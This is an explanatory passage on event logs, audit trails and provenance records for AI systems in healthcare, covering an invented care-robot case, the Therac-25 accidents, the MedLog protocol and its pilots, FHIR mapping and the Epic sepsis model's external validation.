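# Logging and Audit Trails for AI Systems in Caregiving and Clinical Settings

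## Logs, audit trails and medical records

A log is a time-ordered set of entries that a computer system writes automatically as it runs. Hospitals have kept logs for about twenty years to see which staff open which patients' files. AI systems now do a growing share of the work around those files, such as drafting consultation notes, estimating which patients will deteriorate and answering patients' messages. In some homes, they also remind people to take their medicine. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 377 US health systems and providers had tried or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025.

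When an AI system used in care goes wrong, or someone suspects that it did, people turn to its records. They often find records that are complete for the purpose they were designed for, but that purpose was not to investigate failures. This is partly because people use "log", "audit trail", "access log" and "medical record" loosely, so a hospital that has one of these may believe it has the others.

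### An invented case

An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. An 82-year-old woman lives alone with a care robot that reminds her to take her tablets and can call a nurse line. One evening the robot logs "dose taken" although she has not taken the dose, and the next morning her daughter finds her on the floor.

*Responsible Robotics*, a blog post from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), describes a similar case in which an elderly relative lies unconscious while her robot bumps aimlessly about. The family depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer may be unable to find out either. The woman's case here is more awkward because her robot does have a log, but the log is wrong. She may have opened the tablet box and then put the tablets down, or the robot's camera software may have mistaken a raised glass for a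 swallowed pill. Nobody knows yet whether the missed dose was related to the fall, or whether the robot tried to call for help.

### What each record holds

The robot's log for that evening might contain thousands of entries, including battery level, wheel movements, the eight o'clock reminder, a lid opening and "dose taken". An *event record* is the entry, or set of linked entries, that describes one use of an AI model, giving the model's input, version and output. Here, it would describe the use that produced "dose taken". If those two words are the only trace of the decision, the robot has no usable event record, however large its log. Even a perfect event record of that decision would not show that the battery went flat at midnight, which might be why no call went out.

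An *audit trail* is a log kept so that someone else can later establish who or what did what, when, and on what basis. Engineers, by contrast, write debugging logs for themselves, and may overwrite them after a few days or leave out who approved the last update. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call for a trail that exposes any later tampering and links each technical change to the approvals and waivers behind it. They give the hypothetical example of an assistant that drafts notes in primary care. Months after its launch, a patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups to abnormal test results. A log of every draft would show reviewers what the assistant wrote, but they also need to know who extended it from a few early adopters to wider use, and on what assessment of the risk, which that log would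 not record.

Hospitals are most likely to have an *access log* already, which records who opened or changed a patient's file. If a nurse opens a chart at 14:02, two minutes after an AI deterioration score on the same screen turns red, the access log records the nurse's identity, the chart and the time. It does not record the score, and it cannot show whether the score prompted the nurse to open the chart or the nurse was about to open it anyway.

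Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) met this limit with much simpler software in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*. They traced 799 medication alerts sent to the electronic inboxes of 75 primary care physicians in Massachusetts. The logs recorded who opened each alert and exactly when. In 616 cases the researchers could follow what the intended physician did over the next five minutes, and in 208 of those, about a third, the physician went on to view the patient's chart. The researchers warn that causality is hard to prove from this timing. Before they could interpret the log, a physician had to click through the charts of simulated patients so that a data manager could find out which codes the system wrote for each action.

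Access logs leave a wider gap when an AI score is involved, because someone must also establish that the score was displayed. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, call for data that link exposure to the AI output, the action that followed, and the outcome. An access log supplies only part of the data on the action. Noori and colleagues, who propose a separate record for every use of a medical AI model, state that health record audit logs do not capture such use.

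Documentation of the model can't fill this gap either. A *model card* is a short document in which a developer describes a model's design, test results, intended use and known limits. The card for the robot's tablet detector might give its accuracy in testing, but it wouldn't include a record of any actual use, including that evening's. Ojewale and colleagues describe such documents as snapshots.

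*Provenance* is the recorded origin of a piece of information and the steps that changed it. *Provenance vs audit it is not* (2016), a blog post about health data standards, describes a clinician who orders a procedure after looking through much of a patient's chart. The order has one provenance record, which points to the items the clinician judged important. The audit entries cover everything the clinician opened, and a single action usually produces at least two entries because each computer involved writes its own. *Resource AuditEvent*, the specification for these entries from the health data standards body HL7, treats the duplication as useful because a missing or conflicting entry points to a fault. Audit entries are therefore too broad to show what the order was based on, but they include people who only viewed the chart, whom the provenance record omits. For the woman with the robot,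 provenance would show whether "dose taken" was recorded because a nurse watched or was inferred from a lid.

That difference matters once the entry reaches her *medical record*, the account of a patient's health and care that clinicians write in order to treat her. Suppose the tablets are for blood pressure. A doctor opens her file a week later, reads that she takes them every evening, finds the pressure still high and raises the dose. Nothing in the file gives the doctor reason to doubt the entry. The record system usually keeps a log as well, which an investigator can use to find out whether somebody altered an entry afterwards or how long a note went unread. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that ordinary users do not see this log. A log could not replace the record, though, because no doctor could treat the woman from several thousand lines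 about wheels and batteries.

*Monitoring* is the regular review of records from many uses, by people or programs working for them, to notice a fault or a change while there is still time to act. A care agency could store every log from two hundred robots and never learn that "dose taken" entries outnumber the tablets gone from the boxes, because nobody had compared the two. Monitoring cannot replace the individual records. Knowing that 98 in 100 such entries across all the robots are right may reassure the agency, but it does not give the daughter an explanation.

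Usage varies a good deal outside these definitions. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* uses audit log, audit trail and event log interchangeably. Amroze and colleagues separate access logs, which show who opened which part of a record, from audit logs, which track what users created, reviewed or changed. ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* offers a common information model for AI system logs, but it was still a final draft in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture*. Asking to see a sample entry is a good way to check what a product's "audit trail" records.

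### The Therac-25

The case for building audit trails into medical software goes back to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, with little evidence from the machines themselves.

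At the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the printout feature was off, so no paper copy of the treatment data existed. At the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and its display read "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed four times, and the display read "no dose" each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal single treatment.

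In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a radiation therapy machine's display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. Later simulations put the true dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The beam was too intense for the chambers that measured it, so they gave a low reading. A log that accurately copied the display would therefore have recorded an underdose.

The explanation emerged only after a second patient in Tyler received a fatal overdose three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared when she corrected the treatment settings quickly, as a practised typist does. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. The decisive evidence came from the operator's memory, but a timestamped keystroke log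 would probably have recorded it at the first Tyler accident.

At a meeting in March 1987, the clinics that used the Therac-25 raised the lack of a hard-copy audit trail to help them diagnose faults. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's quality assurance manager replied that the computer did not have enough memory for one.

Leveson and Turner argue that investigators need an audit trail to identify the cause of a failure. The Therac-25 software read sensors and sent commands to moving parts. When the machine misbehaved, a sensor might have reported wrongly, the software might have issued a wrong command, or a part might have failed on its own. Investigators cannot distinguish these causes without a trail that saves the software's internal state. After the Hamilton accident, for example, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and told hospitals that its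 repair had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. They conclude that developers should design software from the start to provide information about errors, and that every company building safety-critical systems needs both audit trails and a procedure for analysing incidents at the first sign of a problem.

An audit trail would not have stopped the Therac-25's beam. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths, but it hurt nobody because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Having an audit trail also does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Leveson (2017), looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, found that audit trails were common, but that industries such as aviation collect so much data that they struggle to spot a growing risk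 before an accident.

### Flight recorders and access logs

The aircraft flight recorder was invented because too few witnesses survived to explain crashes. Seven De Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed between 1952 and 1954, and several broke up at high altitude with no survivors. The National Museum of Australia's *Black box flight recorders* describes how David Warren, a chemist at a government laboratory in Melbourne, attended an inconclusive meeting about the crashes and decided that the experts had too little data. His prototype stored four hours of cockpit sound and eight instrument readings taken four times a second. It erased itself unless the aircraft crashed. Warren's paper on the device already had to address pilots' privacy. Australian authorities showed little interest until an airliner crashed at Mackay, Queensland, in 1960 and the judge leading the inquiry pressed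 for recorders, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *David Warren*. In 1967 Australia became the first country to require both voice and data recorders in major aircraft.

Unlike the Tyler operator, the woman on the floor may remember nothing, which would leave investigators without her account, as when an aircraft's crew is lost. The bidt post therefore proposes an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots, but says it is useful only as part of an investigation that also hears from witnesses and experts.

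Access logs, by contrast, were developed to protect privacy. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces those in the US to the health privacy law HIPAA and its Security Rule, which it dates to 2005. A further act in 2009 led to the broad adoption of electronic records, and access logs spread with them. Designers built the logs to answer questions like those listed in *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*, such as which patients' records a user opened and which users opened a patient's record. HL7 still names security administrators, privacy managers and records staff as the main readers. Researchers began using the logs later and had to check by direct observation that the entries meant what they seemed to mean. This history explains why a hospital can have years of excellent access logs but no way to find out what an AI system displayed at a particular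 time.

### Four questions, and who asks them

Someone who opens a system's records after an incident may want to know any of four things:

1. What happened?
2. Why did it happen?
3. Who was responsible?
4. Is it happening to others?

Answering one question may not help answer the next. Counting the tablets left in the woman's box is enough to show that "dose taken" was false, but not whether a sensor, the software or the dispenser was at fault. This is the Hamilton problem on a smaller scale.

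Determining who is responsible depends on facts that machines don't record automatically. One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years and left AECL in 1986. Leveson and Turner report that when lawyers later questioned AECL employees, none could give any information about the programmer's education or experience. For the care robot, the equivalent facts would be who set the reminder times, who approved the latest software update, and whether anyone had told the agency that "dose taken" was an inference.

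The people closest to an incident are the worst placed to answer the fourth question. In January 1986, staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, suspected that the Therac-25 had burned a patient. AECL wrote back that the machine could not have done it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although the company had investigated the Hamilton overdose the previous summer. Yakima's staff had no reason to take the matter further, and a second patient there received an overdose a year later. Even perfect records at Yakima would not have included the Hamilton overdose. Regulators knew little more. A US government study from that period found that the Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

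Six parties will want the robot's records for different reasons. The nurse needs an answer within minutes, because the treatment may depend on which doses the woman has missed. The woman wants to know what happened to her, but the records also show how she spends her evenings at home, which she may not want to share. Her daughter has to decide whether the robot stays. The care agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system in care, and it will look for mistakes by its own staff and for other clients at risk. The manufacturer is the *provider*, the organisation that supplies the system. It is best able to work out why the entry was false, and it also has the most to lose from the answer. The regulator's main concern is the fourth question, which it can settle only if the same basic facts are recorded in a comparable form for other homes and other evenings.

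## What the record of one AI event should contain

Noori and colleagues propose nine fields to make records comparable across institutions. The fields are part of MedLog, a protocol they first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They modelled MedLog on syslog, which network devices from many manufacturers use to send event messages to a central server. MedLog also covers uses with no person present, such as an overnight batch of risk scores or one model calling another. *MedLog* (2026), a notice from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard laboratory that helps run the project, lists four pilots in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam.

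### The nine fields

The *header* contains an identifier for the event, the version of the protocol, the time the software called the model and the time it fetched the data. The two times can differ. If a robot uses a sensor reading from 19:50 to decide at 20:04 whether a tablet has gone, it may reach the wrong answer from a correct reading. Without a header, nobody can match the event to other logs, such as the battery's. The *model instance* field gives the exact model and version, with references to the model card and to a description of the training data. An investigator who finds a fault needs this field to tell which other robots are running the faulty version.

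*User identity* means the person or program that called the model. The record should at least identify the program that made the call and, where possible, trace the chain back to a person, for instance from a reminder schedule to the nurse who wrote the care plan. Noori and colleagues expect this tracing to be easier in an outpatient clinic than on a ward, where a whole team looks after each patient. Without the user identity, a hospital cannot tell whether a doctor requested the model's advice. *Target identity* is the patient, or the insurance claim, that the output concerns. A hospital needs it to find the patients whom a faulty model affected.

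*Inputs* are the measurements that a predictive model received, or the prompt and instructions that a language model received. *Internal artifacts* are by-products of the computation, meant for technical readers: confidence estimates, documents that the model retrieved, reasoning text, or a map of the parts of an image that weighed most. Without the inputs, investigators cannot tell a false sensor reading from a bad inference, which was the difficulty with the Therac-25 at Hamilton. The artifacts matter most for systems that keep a memory or go on learning. Two robots with the same version number may behave differently after a year in different homes, and a snapshot of each robot's memory could explain why. (Whether a model's reasoning text describes how it really reached its answer is a separate question.)

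*Outputs* are the scores, texts and explanations intended for patients or clinicians. Without them, any dispute about what a screen displayed depends on people's memories. *Outcomes* are what happened afterwards, such as whether staff gave the treatment and how the patient fared. Without them, a hospital can't tell how many of its model's alerts were right. Outcomes are the hardest field to fill, because the effect of a recommendation is often indirect, the result may take months to appear, and another organisation may hold the data. Noori and colleagues therefore want each outcome recorded with the strength of its link to the output and the basis for that link.

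*User feedback* is any rating or comment. If the system has no field for feedback, a nurse's phone call about a wrong entry won't appear in the record.

### Building a record from messages

Some of these facts exist before the model answers and others only weeks later, so a MedLog system assembles each record from separate messages. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, version 0.0.1, defines five message types: the start of a run, an internal artifact, content shown to a person, an outcome, and feedback. The start message goes out as the model begins work and contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. The server that collects the messages does not accept edits to them.

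If the robot's software crashes halfway through a decision, it has already sent the start message, so the record shows a call with inputs and no output. If the software wrote its record only after answering, the failed call would be missing from the log, and every call would appear to have succeeded. A missing output could mean either that the model crashed or that it answered but the message containing the answer was lost.

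Outcomes and corrections can be added to the record at any time. When the nurse establishes that "dose taken" was false, the system adds a message and leaves the original entry in place. An investigator can then see both what the agency believed at nine in the evening and what it knew the next day.

Two identifiers link the messages. A *run identifier* is the same for every event in one piece of work, and a *parent identifier* points to the event that a message expands on. Suppose the tablet detector produces "dose taken", and a language model in the robot then writes a summary for the daughter: "Mum took her tablets at eight." If there were no parent identifier, someone reading the two entries might take the summary as confirmation of the detector's finding, when the summary only repeats it.

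In the San Diego pilot, a language model answered questions about sepsis care from patients' notes. The software generated seven answers to each prompt and took a majority vote, so the pilot's 3,766 records are 538 groups of seven. Without run identifiers, an analyst could mistake them for 3,766 separate findings. The specification makes both the run identifier and the parent identifier optional, so an outcome message could meet every requirement without referring to any output. Any hospital that adopts the protocol should require the parent identifier for outcomes and feedback.

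A record can also hold *pointers*, which are references to data stored elsewhere, instead of copies. The Bern pilot, which scored intensive-care patients for organ failure, used pointers to cells in the hospital's database, so the team had to change little in the working system. Pointers also keep sensitive data in fewer places. However, the data they refer to may change. If a laboratory corrects a blood result on Tuesday, a pointer written on Monday may now lead to the corrected value, and the model will appear to have failed to use a number it never received. Noori and colleagues suggest content-addressed references, which software computes from the data. A changed value no longer matches its reference, so an investigator can tell that it has changed, but can recover the old value only if the database kept it.

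### One full record

A full record of the decision behind "dose taken" might look like this, with invented values:

| Time | Message | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20:03:52 | Start | Event A, run 7. Model: tablet detector 4.2, configuration 17. User: reminder schedule, from the care plan entered by the agency's nurse. Target: the woman's client number. Inputs: lid open from 20:03:10 to 20:03:38; pointer to a 40-second camera clip; two tablets due |
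| 20:03:53 | Artifact | Parent A. Hand-to-mouth movement 0.94; tablet visible in hand 0.41; combined score 0.83; threshold 0.80 |
| 20:03:53 | Output | Parent A. "Dose taken" displayed in the agency's app |
| 20:03:55 | Start | Event B, run 7, parent A. Model: summary writer 1.9. Input: "dose taken" |
| 20:03:57 | Output | Parent B. Summary sent to the daughter's phone |
| 09:40 next day | Outcome | Parent A. Nurse finds both evening tablets still in the box. Link: direct observation |
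| 09:45 next day | Outcome | Parent A. Daughter found the woman on the floor. Link: same night, no cause established |
| 10:10 next day | Feedback | Parent A. Nurse marks the entry as wrong |

The nurse can now see that the software inferred "dose taken" from a movement, that the score barely passed the threshold, and that there was little evidence of a tablet in the woman's hand. These values are also consistent with her raising a glass. The camera clip might show what happened, if the pointer to it still works.

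The fall is less clearly linked to the false entry than the tablet count is, and the record lists the two separately. If the agency had entered both simply as outcomes, an analyst later searching for harm from false entries would have counted a fall that may have had nothing to do with the tablets. The record also does not show whether the robot tried to call the nurse line, because that would be a separate event.

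### Volume and detail

A model that scores a patient every five minutes produces 288 records per patient per day. The Bern system ran on that cycle and produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, an average of about 1,056 each, or 3.7 days of continuous scoring. A hospital that scored 500 inpatients this often would produce 144,000 records a day and almost 53 million a year.

How much storage event records need depends on what they contain. If a compact record with identifiers, pointers and a score takes 2 kilobytes, the 500 patients generate 288 megabytes a day, which is very little for a hospital. If the model reads 100 kilobytes of notes for each score and the log copies them every time, the copies add 14.4 gigabytes a day, most of it repeated text.

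Video takes far more storage. A robot that recorded around the clock at one megabit per second would produce 10.8 gigabytes a day, and an agency's two hundred robots would produce more than 2 terabytes. The 40-second clip in the woman's record needs only 5 megabytes. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would generate gigabytes to terabytes per hospital per day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. Where a hospital falls in the MedLog range depends far more on the notes and images it copies than on the number of scores.

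MedLog therefore allows compact records by default and detailed ones on occasion. An institution might keep every artifact during a pilot or just after a major update, and later only for a random sample or for cases that look risky. Where computers and connections are scarce, a system can start with just the header, model and output, and store records on the device until it can send them. Such a record of the woman's evening would include the time, "detector 4.2" and "dose taken", but not the score or the clip.

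Choosing by risk has a serious weakness, which Noori and colleagues acknowledge. It favours cases that people already recognise as unusual. "Dose taken" is the robot's most ordinary entry, so a rule that saved details only for missed doses and alarms would have discarded the details the daughter needs. A random sample would catch some false entries of this kind, though probably not hers. An agency could instead keep the details of every decision for a short time, then delete them unless somebody reports a problem.

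Leaving out whole events does more damage. In the Vietnamese pilot, which watched tetanus patients through a wearable sensor, the software created a record only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50 percent. A reviewer can use those records to count false alerts, but not to count the patients who got worse while the model's estimate stayed at 40 percent.

### Records of changes

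The threshold in the woman's record was 0.80. Suppose it had been 0.90 until three weeks earlier, and that the robot asks, "Have you taken your tablets?" when a score is below the threshold. Under the old setting, a score of 0.83 would have led to that question. The record of the call doesn't show that the threshold changed, and the model's version number stayed the same because the detector did not change.

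This calls for another kind of entry, which describes a change to the system rather than a use of it. Ojewale and colleagues set out what such entries should contain. Some come from software, for example when a team fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data), completes a deployment, or changes a prompt template or other setting. Others record people's decisions. An *approval* authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A *waiver* permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a signed-off statement, for instance that testing is complete. Each decision entry lists the decision's owner, the reasons for it, the models or deployments it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

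Two entries would be enough for the robot. One would state that configuration 17 replaced configuration 16 in all of the agency's robots on a certain date and lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. The other would name the manager at the manufacturer who approved the change and give the reason, which was that clients had complained about being asked after they had already taken their tablets. It might also include a condition that the agency compare entries with tablet counts for a month. The daughter would then have a starting point for her question about responsibility, and the agency could search for other clients at risk by listing every "dose taken" since that date with a score between 0.80 and 0.90.

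That search needs both kinds of record and a shared identifier. Ojewale and colleagues give every entry a common core that includes the model, the dataset and the deployment. MedLog's model field identifies the model and its version and covers edits made to the model at the time of use, but an alarm threshold may sit in the software around the model. A call record should therefore also identify the configuration. In the Bern system, for example, the software silenced further alarms for a set period after each alarm, and for longer if the patient stayed at high risk. If two equal scores came an hour apart, the first could sound an alarm and the second produce none. The team recorded the alarm as well as the score, so an analyst can tell the two events apart.

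The reference material an AI system uses changes too. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) describes an unbuilt system that would answer doctors' questions from a library of guidelines. It would log every update to the library alongside the answers, so that a reviewer could find out which guidelines the system had when it gave each answer.

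A system that makes millions of calls a year may go through only a few dozen changes, so there is little reason to sample or shorten the records of those changes. These records are harder to obtain, because the manufacturer makes many of the changes and the agency may never hear of them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to share its full log could publish signed references to particular entries, with a few harmless details such as version numbers. They also caution that a sequence of events does not establish a cause. The lower threshold explains why the robot did not ask its question, but not why the woman left her tablets in the box or whether she would have taken them if the robot had asked.

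### PROV and FHIR

Existing standards can represent most of this information. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes where data came from in terms of *entities* (pieces of data or other things), *activities* (which use entities and produce new ones), and *agents* (which are responsible for activities). Noori and colleagues map a MedLog record and its parts to entities, the model's run to an activity, and the model and its user to agents. The detector's run used the camera clip and generated "dose taken", and the daughter's summary derives from that output, so a reader can follow the links from the summary back to the clip. PROV can also describe a change, with the manager as an agent, the approval as an activity, and configuration 17 as an entity.

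FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, stores audit entries in *AuditEvent* resources and provenance in separate *Provenance* resources. A failed call can have an AuditEvent but no Provenance, because it produces no information. The same applies to a score that is displayed but not saved. HL7 notes that servers generally don't allow AuditEvents to be updated or deleted, which suits MedLog's unalterable messages.

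AuditEvent began as a security record, but HL7's *auditevent definitions* now include maintenance and performance analysis among its purposes. HL7 Austria's draft *Resource Profile* (2026) adapts AuditEvent to the operation of AI systems. In the draft of FHIR's next release, HL7 states that AuditEvent is not meant to replace other logs. A hospital would keep its detailed MedLog records and use AuditEvents to make them searchable alongside its other records.

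HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide in trial use, requires the label "Artificial Intelligence asserted" on every item of data that an AI system produces or alters. The label would have given the doctor who raised the woman's dose a reason to doubt the entry. It does not show how much the AI contributed or whether a person checked the result. Those details belong in a Provenance resource, which the guide leaves optional, so its absence is not evidence that a person wrote the entry.

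| MedLog field | PROV | FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time and identifier of the activity | AuditEvent; time in Provenance |
| Model instance | Software agent | Device, linked to a model card |
| User identity | Agent | Agent in AuditEvent or Provenance |
| Target identity | Entity | Patient |
| Inputs | Entities that the activity used | Entities in Provenance, including the prompt |
| Internal artifacts | Entities that the activity generated | No dedicated place in the guide |
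| Outputs | Entities that the activity generated | The labelled item, which Provenance points to |
| Outcomes | Later entities | Separate items, such as an Observation or Condition |
| User feedback | Later entities | Human checks only, as an agent in Provenance |

MedLog and FHIR use the words "target" and "outcome" differently, which can mislead anyone converting records between them. The target is the patient in MedLog but the item the AI produced in FHIR Provenance. The outcome is what happened to the patient in MedLog but whether the operation succeeded in a FHIR AuditEvent. Software that matches fields by name could therefore report that a patient did well when the system had only returned a score.

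### Logs and reruns

*AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues that medicine should demand logs that let people check a language model's output afterwards. Language models are probabilistic and depend heavily on their environment, so the paper rejects exact reruns as neither realistic nor especially useful. On that view, a hospital that keeps very little can't rely on running the model again when somebody complains.

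A rerun may produce a different output because a language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, the provider may have replaced the model since, and the patient's notes may have new entries.

The San Diego pilot shows how much the random draw alone changes answers, because its software drew seven answers to the same prompt from the same model. The researchers compared the answers in pairs, so when one answer differs from six identical ones, 15 of the 21 pairs match, or 71 percent. Agreement averaged 95.4 percent, and all seven answers matched for 83.6 percent of patient-question combinations. Agreement was perfect on whether the patient was pregnant, but only 86.4 percent on infections, which the model had to work out from free-text notes.

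An immediate rerun would therefore usually have given the same answer, so the argument from randomness is weaker than the title of *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* suggests. Reruns were least consistent on questions of interpretation, which are also the ones people are likely to dispute. San Diego was also a favourable case because the hospital ran its own copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1, and could keep that version for as long as it liked. If a hospital uses a model on a provider's servers, the same version may no longer be available a year later.

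Many medical models involve no random draw. The Bern system used decision trees, which return the same score for the same inputs. The robot's detector may work the same way. But to rerun it, the agency would need the clip, the lid times, the version and the configuration, which make up most of the record. The need for this information is the better argument for logging, and it applies to every kind of model. *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* similarly says that people would still need to know the model, version, inputs and settings behind an output even if reruns became much more reliable.

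Reruns are still useful once the log exists, because the log contains only the one answer the model gave. Running the same prompt a hundred times would show whether a dangerous answer was rare or typical, and running the robot's detector on the same clip with the glass masked out would test whether the glass caused the error.

### Cost, unread records and unused outputs

Disk space is a modest part of the cost if the records are compact. Connecting each product to the log takes more work. Noori and colleagues propose intercepting calls at a gateway, a program that handles all traffic to and from a model, so that nobody has to alter the model. The gateway can record the prompt and the answer, but it cannot detect whether the answer reached a screen, so the clinician's software has to report that. Logging can also run in the background so that it never delays an alert.

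Records should continue to include the inputs, version and configuration after a model's initial use, because a fault can appear years after launch and these fields are easy to keep. It is reasonable to stop keeping artifacts sooner. In the January 2026 ballot version of its transparency guide, HL7 calls its most comprehensive level very verbose and says that it may not be justified beyond a model's initial use.

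A second complaint is that nobody will read millions of records, which is largely true of routine review. Ojewale and colleagues accept that people will need software to summarise the entries and pick out anomalies. Noori and colleagues add that somebody must be responsible for the review and decide which events to examine. An unread record can still be valuable after an incident, as a flight recorder is after a crash. Until then, somebody could steal the private information it holds.

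If managers judge a department by its logged errors, staff can make it look better by logging fewer of them. Noori and colleagues therefore want hospitals to decide in advance how they will analyse the records and who will be responsible for the results.

The record should include outputs that a clinician saw but did not use, even though these are the hardest to record without misleading later readers. A doctor may glance at a sepsis score, disagree with it and treat the patient on other grounds. If the record links the score to the treatment, a later reader may conclude that the AI guided the doctor, or that the doctor recklessly ignored it. Omitting unused outputs would be worse, because nobody could then find out how often doctors overrule the model, or how often they are right to.

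It helps to record separately that the model produced an output, that a screen displayed it, that someone opened it, and that someone acted on it. MedLog doesn't clearly distinguish the first two. Noori and colleagues define outputs as content intended for people, while Zitnik Lab's specification describes content shown to them. An alert generated while a nurse's tablet is off fits only the first description.

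In the Vietnamese pilot, an alert counted as handled if it prompted the clinician to interact with the software, and as ignored otherwise. "Ignored" would therefore cover both a doctor who read the alert but was already treating the patient and one who never looked. A short reason from the clinician would distinguish these cases, but clinicians annotated only 1,105 of the pilot's 3,406 records, and no nurse will explain 288 scores per patient per day. Software could ask for a reason only when someone dismisses an alarm, and otherwise leave the field empty. An empty field should mean that the reason is unknown, and nobody should read it as agreement.

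## Designed parameters and observed behaviour

Full event records let an investigator establish what a system did. To decide whether it went wrong, the investigator must compare the records with something else, such as the manufacturer's specification, the settings the hospital chose, or what happened to the patient, and the conclusion often depends on which comparison is used.

For example, an infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that staff enter. Suppose the manufacturer specifies that the flow stays within 5 percent of that rate. A hospital configures the pump for morphine at 1 milligram per millilitre, and a nurse programs 2 millilitres an hour, intending to give 2 milligrams an hour. But the pharmacy has sent a syringe with twice that concentration. Over three hours the pump delivers 6 millilitres, as programmed, and logs a dose of 6 milligrams, although the patient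 has received 12.

An engineer who tested this pump would find nothing wrong with it, and the programmed rate matches the prescription. Staff can find the error only by comparing the configured strength with the syringe's label. The volume logged as "delivered" may also differ from what the patient received, because many pumps calculate it from the movement of their own motor. If the tube has slipped out of the vein, the log can still show a full dose. Even when the true dose is known, its effect on the patient may be uncertain. If the patient's breathing slows, morphine is the obvious explanation, but pneumonia could also be the cause.

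An investigator needs to establish separately what the manufacturer specified, how the site configured the device, what the device did, and what happened to the patient afterwards. The device's *designed parameters* are its specification, its configuration and any accuracy measured in tests. Its *observed behaviour* is what it did in use, as far as records can show. The patient's outcome depends on the illness, the staff and luck as well as on the device.

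On the evening before the woman's fall, her robot's detector produced a score above the configured threshold, so the software wrote "dose taken". The manufacturer could truthfully tell her daughter that the robot had worked as designed, even though the tablets were still in the box.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known gap between stated and observed accuracy in hospital AI concerns a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

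*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

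Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues at Michigan tested how well the original model predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it. Its AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

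Neither result appeared in the model's documentation, and it took a university hospital with its own researchers to find them, well after the model was in wide use. An event log should let a hospital make the same comparison while using the model.

### Four deployments of MedLog

Noori and colleagues tried this with their nine-field protocol in four places:

| Place | What the model did | Duration | Patients | Records |
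|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of failing circulation or breathing in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of severe tetanus | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for a sepsis quality report | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The people who designed MedLog also ran these pilots and analysed the results. They did not compare their hospitals with others that kept ordinary records, so the pilots show what a capable team found with such logs, but not whether it would have found the same things without them. One author works for Epic, which supplied the New York model.

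The record counts can also overstate how much independent evidence there is. The Bern records come from only 212 patients, and two scores taken five minutes apart from the same person are almost the same observation. To account for this, the researchers resampled whole patients rather than single records when they calculated their margins of error.

### Alarms and old blood tests in Bern

The Bern team developed its system, BEACON, using records of over 55,000 patients from the same intensive care unit. They held back the last year of data for testing and set the alarm threshold to catch 80 percent of failures in that test set. Because the hospital replaced its data system in 2024, the team also remapped the inputs, tested the models on records from the new system, and ran them silently for a short time before any clinician saw an alarm.

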